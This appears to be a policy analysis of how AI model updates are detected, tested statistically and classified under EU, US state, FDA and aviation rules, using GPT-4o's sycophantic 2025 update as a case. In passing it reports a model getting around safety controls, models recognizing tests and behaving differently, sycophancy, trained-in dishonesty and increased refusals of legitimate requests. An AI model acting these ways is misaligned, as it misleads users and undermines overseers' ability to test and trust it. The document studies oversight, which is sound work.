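Even a short delay matters when a model has so many users. Suppose an update seriously harms one person in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would probably harm nobody, but a release to 500 million would harm about 5,000. Eprex's side effect was also too rare for an ordinary trial to detect, but a language model can reach far more people in its first week than Eprex did in years.

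Releasing an update to a small group first would limit how many people are exposed to a problem, but it helps only if the company measures something that would reveal the problem. OpenAI did try its update on a small group, but the group liked it, so their approval did not reveal the problem.

Rollback is therefore a reasonable substitute for prior approval when a fault would be obvious, common and easy to reverse, such as badly formatted answers. It is a much weaker substitute when a change might cause rare or lasting harm, or harm that users enjoy at first. Rollback also requires the company to know which change to reverse. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but it introduced two more faults while still investigating and did not fix the last of them until April 20.

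## Measuring the difference between an old and a new version

If the description of an update doesn't reliably predict its effects, a regulator could instead classify the update after the company makes it, by measuring how much the model's behavior has changed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a study of this approach in October 2025.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) ask when a company has changed a model so much that European law should treat it as a new one. They are outside experts, and their proposals are not Commission policy. They consider measuring a change in behavior by testing both versions and comparing the results, or estimating it from facts about the modification, such as how much computing it took.

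### Distances between capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of scores for broad abilities. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) recommends the four abilities in the table below. The scores come from a set of more than 16,000 questions, and a language model rates how much each question demands of each ability. To score a model's reasoning, testers leave out questions that demand more of another ability than of reasoning, group the rest by how much reasoning they demand, and find the level at which the model answers half of the questions correctly.

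Burden and colleagues suggest tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. On that scale, a rise of 0.3 means the model can handle questions that only half as many people could answer.

The simplest ways to compare an old profile, a, with a new one, b, are

L1 = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

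L∞ = the largest of |a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|, …, |aₙ − bₙ|

The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the abilities, while the L∞ distance counts only the biggest change. Suppose a company updates a model twice, with these invented results:

| Ability | Original | After first update | After second update | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
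| Learning and abstraction | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Each update has an L1 distance of 0.5, and the L1 distance from the original to the final version is 1.0. The L∞ distance is 0.3 for each update but only 0.4 for both together. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because successive changes add up this way if the updates affect different abilities or change each ability in the same direction. If a third update undid the other two, the distance from the original would return to zero.

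If the regulator's limit were 0.8, neither update would exceed it alone, but the two together would. The regulator would notice this only by comparing the latest version with the original, much as the FAA adds an airplane's earlier weight increases to any new increase.

Suppose the second update also makes the model flatter its users and obey more harmful requests. The L1 distance is still 1.0, because the profile measures what the model can do, and these changes affect its propensities, or what it tends to do. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o generally did well in mathematics and coding, so a capability profile might have shown little wrong with it.

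Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work. One difficulty is choosing the units. If the share of harmful requests that the model obeys rises from 1 to 5 percent, and the tester enters the rise as 0.04, the distance goes from 1.00 to 1.04. A fivefold increase in harmful answers would then add less to the distance than a slight improvement in reading comprehension.

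### Agreement on individual answers

Two versions can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also consider Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed for multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the agreement between the two models. For each question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages the totals over all the questions. E is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

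E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answers, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options in a question. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose the old and new versions each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90 percent of the time. If the tester treats each chosen option as having a probability of 1, E is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653, and CAPA is about 0.71. The average score has not changed, but the old version could have been right and the new one wrong on 5 percent of all the questions.

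CAPA has a drawback for comparing versions: a model can score low against an exact copy of itself. If both copies give the correct answer a probability of 80 percent on every two-option question, A and E are both 0.68 and CAPA is zero. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to measure whether different models make the same mistakes, and these copies make their mistakes at random. A regulator would first have to compare the old version with itself, then check whether the new version scores lower against the old one.

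Pacchiardi and colleagues favor profiles for general-purpose models because CAPA depends more on the choice of questions than profiles do. A set of questions broad enough to represent the model's overall behavior would be impractical. CAPA suits a regulator who cares about changes in one field.

They do not say how large a distance, or how low a CAPA, should make a modified model count as new. They regard this as mostly a policy choice and had no data on how many modified models each threshold would classify as new.

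### Estimating a change without testing it

Testing both versions thoroughly takes time, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also list proxies that might predict the result:

- the kind of alteration, such as fine-tuning, removing weights or rounding them;
- the money and computing it took;
- the amount and variety of data;
- its strength, such as how many weights changed or how coarsely the developer rounded them.

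Nobody has yet shown that these proxies work. Researchers could test them by taking a common training method, systematically varying the data and computing on several models, and measuring how far each profile moves. If a proxy predicted the distance well, a regulator could turn a limit on the distance into a limit on the proxy. The regulator would need separate limits for different training methods. It would also have to consider the company's aim, because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

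The experiments on narrow training suggest that proxies will be less reliable for propensities. Training GPT-4o on insecure code had very different effects from training it on nearly identical code for a security course, although both runs would have used about the same amount of data and computing.

The study also leaves out some updates that matter to users. It treats better prompts and new tools as changes to the surrounding system, not to the model. It exempts changes to the software that runs a model if the outputs stay identical, but a company may not know whether the outputs have changed, as Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 showed.

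A more ambitious approach would guarantee in advance that a certain amount of fine-tuning cannot change a model's behavior by more than a stated distance. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. In general, nobody can predict how training on new data will change a language model before seeing the data. A company and a regulator could still agree on the tests in advance, as drug companies do with comparability protocols, because that does not require predicting the results.

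### How many tests a rare behavior needs

Suppose a company sends a new version n requests and it never misbehaves. If the true rate of misbehavior is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 requests:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the company needs about 3,000 clean trials to say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, after n clean trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. At 90 percent confidence, which *SignalCount* (2026) uses for a similar problem, the limit is about 2.3/n.

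A handful of trials provides little evidence of whether a model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. Five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed one. The researchers suspected a silent update, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance.

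Detecting a change in a rare behavior takes many more trials than setting an upper limit on it. The approximate number for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, known as 80 percent power. If misbehavior doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, n is roughly 23,500. The tester would be comparing about 24 failures in the old version with 47 in the new one.

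Some troubling behavior is rarer still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. Detecting a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent would take about 235,000 trials per version.

Large companies can run automated tests on roughly this scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compared that model with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks. Better sampling can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given request with 5 percent of the samples that simple repetition would need. But if people have to read the answers, 23,500 trials per version is a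 lot of work for a product that changes every month.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester who rewords one request 3,000 times learns much less about the other requests users will send than about that one.

### False alarms

A company that measures many behaviors will find that some of them seem to change by chance. If it tests 20 independent measures at the 5 percent level, the probability that a harmless update sets off at least one alarm is

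1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If every alarm meant waiting for approval, about 64 percent of harmless updates would have to wait. Testing each measure at the 0.25 percent level would bring the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5 percent. But detecting the rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would then take about 45,000 trials per version, nearly twice as many.

Checking the results repeatedly until one looks significant also causes false alarms. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets:

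1. The tester sends the same requests to both versions, and a program scores each answer for one behavior, such as toxicity.
2. A small neural network, trained on the earlier rounds, bets that it can tell the two versions' scores apart.
3. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all its winnings again in each round. The tester can reduce the payouts so that betting on small, acceptable differences is unprofitable.
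4. If the bettor ever has 20 units, the tester concludes that the behavior has changed.

If the behavior has not changed by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent, however often the tester checks. Richter and colleagues tried the strictest form of the test, which tolerates no change, on copies of an open Llama model whose safety training they had undone to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80 percent of the time.

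If the bettor never reaches 20 units, the versions may be alike, or the tester may have stopped too soon.

### Showing that a difference is small

The same ambiguity affects regression tests, which check whether an update has made something worse. Testers commonly pass an update unless they find a statistically significant decline. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at handling hateful requests that include images, but that the decline was not statistically significant. The decline may have been trivial, or the test may have been too small to confirm it.

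Outsiders can't tell the difference without knowing the number of test items. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the same system card omitted this number for an internal test of how often the model makes things up.

An equivalence test, like the FDA's bioequivalence standard, instead makes the company prove that the difference lies within a margin chosen beforehand. Suppose the old version of a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, and the company sets a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction. Here are three invented results:

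| Requests per version | New refusal rate | 90 percent confidence interval for the change, in points | Does a regression test find a decline? | Are the versions equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | −8.2 to +0.2 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 94% | −2.7 to +0.7 | No | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 94% | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 requests, the new version passes the regression test even though it gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the old one. With 5,000 requests, it fails the test because of a decline the company had decided in advance to accept. If the two versions really refuse equally often, the company needs about 2,000 requests per version for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence, or about 8,000 if it halves the margin.

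Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both kinds of rule in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. Their simulated update had 32 measures with 512 examples each, and was slightly worse than the tolerance on one of them. A rule that blocked release only for statistically significant harm released the update in 99.7 percent of trials. A rule that required proof of acceptable performance on every measure released it in 2.6 percent. With only one measure, the first rule's release rate fell to 92.7 percent. The rate was higher with 32 measures because guarding against false alarms across all of them also makes real harm harder to detect.

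The stricter rule often rejects good updates. If a harmless update has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent equivalence tests, it has only about a 1 percent chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80 percent, the company in the refusal example would need about 4,200 requests per measure for each version, or 84,000 per version across all 20 measures. Zhang and colleagues tried their rule on small models that recognize handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 examples of each digit, it rejected every update, including some that were more accurate on average.

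#### Choosing the margin

A small margin on the refusal rate can allow a large increase in harmful answers. With a margin of two percentage points, refusals of harmful requests could fall from 95 to 93 percent, which would raise harmful answers from 5 to 7 percent, an increase of two-fifths. If the old version refused 99.9 percent of harmful requests, the same margin would let harmful answers become 21 times as common. The FDA's bioequivalence limit of 80 percent would be far too loose here because it would let the refusal rate fall from 95 to 76 percent. For severe harms, it makes more sense to set the margin as a ratio between the new and old rates of harmful answers, although showing that a rare rate has not risen by a quarter takes a very large number of trials.

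The direction of the change matters too. More refusals of harmful requests are welcome, so the company might have to show only that these refusals have not fallen too far. But it would also need a separate test with harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. Anthropic reported that, in one set of cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more requests that it should have answered.

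The company also has to set the margin before it sees the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a 5-point margin that the researchers chose because the differences they cared about were 30 to 48 points. If testers instead calculate the narrowest margin their data would pass, they can rule out larger differences, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that this does not show equivalence.

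A regulator could use equivalence tests to classify updates. An update that passed every test could be released with a notice, and any other could wait for review. The regulator would have to approve the tests and limits beforehand, as with a comparability protocol. It would also have to guard against companies submitting candidates until one passed. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a company tested 100 candidate models that were all slightly too harmful, and at least one passed 97.5 percent of the time.

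Small declines can also accumulate over many releases. With a 2-point margin for each update, ChatGPT's 11 default-model changes in a year could have lowered the refusal rate from 95 to 73 percent without any update failing its test. Comparing every new version with the same reference version would prevent this.

### Behavior that nobody thought to test

None of these statistics can detect a change in a behavior that the company does not measure, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. Chishti and colleagues point out that engineers can systematically cover the range of possible inputs when they test ordinary software, but no comparable method exists for a model that accepts any request in natural language.

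Companies can at least check whether an update brings back past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests that includes those failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the documents the system relies on change substantially. Unlike the Joint Research Centre's study, this recommendation covers prompt updates as well as new weights.

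Some behaviors are also hard to score even when the company knows to look for them. Richter and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to measure deception from a model's answers alone, and that their test is not designed to find a change that appears only after a rare trigger. Many companies use another language model as the grader, but Goel and colleagues found that such graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. A company that has its old model grade the new one could therefore get results that are too favorable.

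Some recent models also show signs of recognizing tests, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model made significantly more remarks about being evaluated than earlier models did.

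## How laws and companies classify changes to AI models

Most AI rules classify an update by facts that are easier to establish than how much the model's behavior has changed. These include whether the company planned for the change, how much computing it took, whether the result counts as a new model, and whether the model has become more capable.

### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system, which checks the system against requirements in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

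The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan (European Commission, *Article 3*). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The same retraining could therefore be substantial for one company and routine for another, depending on what each wrote in its initial assessment.

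Article 43(4) of the amended AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). This requirement is usually weaker than the FDA's prior approval because, for seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved.

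The Act is less clear about whether a change's class depends on its potential or actual effects. The definition applies when compliance "is affected", but the explanatory text in Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The answer determines whether good test results can spare a provider a new assessment. Drug companies and the FDA argued over the same point in 1999.

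If a system continues to learn after release, changes to its performance do not count as substantial as long as the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation.

#### A hiring tool with four updates

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, universities and technology companies, has examined how these provisions would work in practice. In CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

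- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It regularly retrains the system on the last 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy among demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

The answer depends partly on how broadly the vendor wrote its first assessment, so vendors have a reason to make it broad. A vendor that lists "replacement of the underlying model" as a planned change might avoid reassessment for the update most likely to alter the system's behavior. Schnurr notes that even planned learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but someone still has to make those limits specific enough to test.

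When a modified product needs a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers skip repeat tests of aspects that the modification did not affect. Schnurr considers this guide a model for the AI Act. The rule is similar to the FAA's affected area, and it is just as hard to apply to language models.

#### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were lacking. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), an updated briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

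In mid-2026 there was also still no official guidance on substantial modifications. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the resulting obligations to later guidelines.

The Omnibus also gives older systems something like an aircraft's original certification basis. A high-risk system put on the market before the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the provider has put even one copy on the market by then, it can keep selling others of the same design under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

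The original Act's recitals treat a "significant" design change as a substantial modification. A vendor with an old hiring tool therefore has a strong reason to describe its updates as minor, or to stop improving the tool. Aircraft makers had a similar reason to keep modifying old designs before the FAA changed its rule in 2000.

### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

A company that makes medical devices must normally file again with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the company can later make the planned changes without filing again. The idea is the same as a drug company's comparability protocol, but the FDA has written detailed guidance on using change control plans for AI.

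That guidance, which the FDA issued in final form in December 2024, asks for three things:

1. A description of each planned modification, specific enough for the company to test.
2. A protocol that explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and deliver it to users, including the results that the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the risks and benefits of each modification, of how the modifications affect one another, and of their combined effect.

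The third item covers combinations of changes, which the drug rule's classes mostly do not address. If a modified version fails the agreed tests, the company cannot release it under the plan.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020. The software shows medical staff how to move the probe when taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's regulation for this type of software requires a protocol that identifies how large a future change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the protocol must include the measurements, limits and methods of analysis that the company will use.

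Such a plan suits Caption Guidance because the software does one task, and cardiologists can judge whether an image is good enough for a diagnosis. The company therefore knows what to test if it retrains the software on more scans. The plan would be much harder to write for a chatbot, which users might ask for help with tasks as different as checking a contract and discussing a divorce.

### Systems with no assessed baseline

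Schnurr's main objection to the EU definition is that it compares a modified system with a previously assessed one. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT usually have no conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare an update with.

A company can also turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one without altering it. If a business uses a chatbot's interface to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the business becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. The outcome is less clear when a company gives all its employees a chatbot and some in human resources start using it to summarize résumés and compare candidates. Nobody there has modified the chatbot or decided to deploy a high-risk system. An AI agent that can plan and use tools might even start doing such work as part of a broader task.

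This objection is sound for the definition as written, but a regulator could still create a baseline by choosing a reference version of a general-purpose model and comparing each later version with it. The comparison would be limited to the behaviors tested. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already creates a narrower baseline, since companies that sign it must explain in writing why they consider certain severe risks acceptable.

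#### An allowed update in a hospital

A system with a good baseline can still cause trouble elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

| System | What it does | What it receives from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | Nothing from the other three |
| B | Suggests doses of anesthetic during surgery | The risk rating from A |
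| C | Warns staff if a patient gets worse on the ward | The risk rating from A, which sets how sensitive its alarms are |
| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | The probability of deterioration from C |

The vendor of system A retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" rating from A now refers to a different group of patients from the one the other vendors used to test B and C.

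Suppose some elderly patients move from high risk to medium risk. The new rating may be more accurate, but system C now uses looser alarm limits for those patients and may warn the nurses later, even though C's vendor has changed nothing. System D then receives different estimates from C, which could also affect decisions about who leaves intensive care.

The FAA would look for these effects by asking which areas the change affects, including parts that nobody altered. The AI Act has no equally clear way to require this across several companies' products. Schnurr finds that the Act has few provisions on how companies should tell one another about modifications. The vendor of A may not know that C exists, and the vendor of C may not learn that A has changed. Only the hospital can see all four systems, but it may lack the technical information to test them together.

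The example shows that a vendor can classify an update correctly, test it properly and improve its own product while making a neighboring product less safe. Because the example is hypothetical, it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

### Computing as a measure of change

The European Commission classifies general-purpose models partly by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, with exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and adds duties such as evaluating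 the model and reporting serious incidents.

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a change is significant if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation. A company that does not know the original figure can use one-third of the general threshold instead, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

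Few modifications come close. The European Commission notes that training computation is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. If a company fine-tunes all the weights of an existing model, the number of weights is the same in both cases, so the comparison depends on the amount of text. Suppose a developer trained the original on 10 trillion tokens. An outside company then fine-tunes it once on 6,000 programming examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens:

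(10,000,000,000,000 / 3) / 3,000,000 ≈ 1.1 million

The fine-tuning would have to be about 1.1 million times larger to reach the threshold. Yet in Betley's experiments, 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model recommend violence. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. When one does, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data.

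The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but chose it partly because companies can estimate it easily. Measuring computation is a reasonable way to spare thousands of small developers from documenting a whole model they did not build, but it won't reliably identify the updates that make a model dangerous.

The one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer's own later versions belong to the same model's lifecycle and do not become new models merely through further training. The amount of computing therefore does not sort the developer's own updates into classes, though the developer must still keep the documentation current throughout the lifecycle.

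In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", in which a company considers whether its modification could introduce or increase a risk. Scanning would catch small modifications with an obvious danger, such as training a model to give medical advice. It would not help much when nobody can foresee the danger. Their proposal to keep a copy of the base model may be more useful in those cases. If a modified model produces something harmful, testers can give the base model the same request and find out whether the problem was already there.

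### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

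The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Developers can choose criteria that suit their models, and outsiders can at least read and criticize those criteria. But two companies could reach different conclusions about the same kind of update while both following the law.

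The law also limits what the report must assess to catastrophic risks. These are risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. An update that made a chatbot encourage millions of people to make bad decisions might do great harm without any single incident reaching either threshold.

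New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As in California, new and substantially modified models trigger requirements. The two states differ more on deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

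Both laws require disclosure, but neither requires a state agency to approve an update. In that respect they are closer to the FDA's annual report than to its supplements, although the developer must publish its report by the time of release.

### Time, capability and incidents

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines several triggers. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, including why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

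The company must update that report if it has grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined those reasons. For example, further training may have changed the model's capabilities, customers may be using it in new ways, or a serious incident may have occurred. New testing methods can also trigger an update, even if the model hasn't changed. When the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change.

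For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, except for models that have not changed or will soon have a more capable successor. This deadline limits how long small changes can accumulate before someone reviews them together. Schnurr similarly suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates to a high-risk system amounts to a substantial modification.

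Of the AI rules, the Code comes closest to the FAA's basic test, which is whether old evidence still applies. The Code's weakness is that the company makes the first judgment, so a company that wrongly believes an update is subtle has no reason to reopen its assessment.

Companies' own frameworks have moved away from numerical triggers. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing, which also counts improvements in training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. Their later versions rely more on regular reports and judgment:

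| Framework | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | A risk report every three to six months; further discussion when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model or agent that advances the frontier of capability; an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability; new conditions of use that make the old assessment inapplicable |
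| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | The first release of a frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

These frameworks concentrate on whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. A large gain in capability is a sensible warning sign for those dangers but is less useful for detecting changes in what a model tends to do. For example, the business training that contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 could make a model less trustworthy without making it much more capable.

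### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about software that learns. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops training before it goes into service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt during use. The agency plans to proceed incrementally, starting with simpler and less critical uses.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists pilots or works in a team with them. The guidance covers only models that finish training before they enter service. Applicants must define the conditions in which the component should work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test how well the model performs on data not used in training.

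The applicant then has to verify the component again after adapting it for the aircraft's computer, because steps such as rounding the weights can alter its outputs. In late 2025, EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI, building on this guidance.

So far, neither agency has offered a general route for approving a safety-critical component that keeps learning in flight. A manufacturer can collect data from aircraft in service, retrain the model on the ground and install the new version, but this changes the type design and needs approval like any other change. Airplanes of the same design should therefore contain the same model. If each model learned from its own flights, these airplanes would gradually become different products.

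The Digital Omnibus leaves this approach in place. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments, explains that regulators writing aviation rules for AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The exemption for systems that continue to learn is in a different part of the Act from those requirements, so it does not by itself permit learning in flight.

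### The GPT-4o update under each rule

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT sycophantic, is a useful test of these rules because OpenAI has described what it changed and which tests it ran. In the table, each rule is treated as if it had been in force and, where its terms allow, had covered ChatGPT. The aviation and drug entries are analogies.

| Rule | Likely classification | Requirement before release |
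|---|---|---|
| FAA | Major; significant only if it invalidated earlier assumptions | Show that the change and everything it affects meet the standards; get approval |
| FDA drug classes | Probably a major process change | Wait for approval |
| FDA change control plan | Covered only if the plan listed this kind of retraining | Pass the agreed tests, or file again |
| EU AI Act: substantial modification | None, because ChatGPT has no conformity assessment | None under this provision |
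| EU computing threshold | A later version of the same model | Keep the documentation current |
| California and New York | Depends on the model's size and OpenAI's own criteria | Publish a report if the modification is substantial |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on whether it undermined the case that severe risks were acceptable | If so, complete a new risk assessment |
| OpenAI's own framework | Probably an ordinary update, without a large gain in capability | No new capability assessment |

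The drug classification treats training as a manufacturing process. OpenAI added a reward signal during the last stage of training, which resembles a process change after the last intermediate step in making an active ingredient. The FDA classifies such changes as major. If OpenAI had filed on April 24 and the review had taken the full four months, it could have released the update in late August. If it had persuaded the FDA that the change was only moderate, it could have released the update in late May.

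A delay alone would not have revealed the flattery, because a reviewer would have seen the same favorable evidence that OpenAI saw. A change control plan would not have helped either if the agreed tests had been the ones OpenAI used.

The aviation rule might have done better, largely regardless of whether the change was significant, because it requires an applicant to show that everything the change affects still complies with the relevant standards. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. If those guidelines had been part of the certification basis, OpenAI would have had to produce evidence about sycophancy once someone recognized that the update affected how the model talked to people. This was not hard to recognize, since OpenAI's own release note mentioned changes to the model's conversation.

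The advisory committee's 2026 proposal would also have helped, because it treats an area as affected when an investigation is inconclusive, and nobody had resolved the expert testers' concern. But the Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for caution, because Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to a rule that should have covered it.

Most of the AI rules would have missed the update because they were written to address other problems. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but the term refers to deliberate or large-scale distortion of people's beliefs and behavior, and OpenAI could reasonably have thought that a friendlier chatbot did not qualify. About ten days before releasing the update, OpenAI had also stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks in its framework.

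Incident rules could have applied afterward. The AI Act counts serious harm to a person's health as a serious incident, so a case in which the updated model encouraged someone to stop taking an essential medicine could have qualified. But someone would first have had to learn of the case and connect it to the update.

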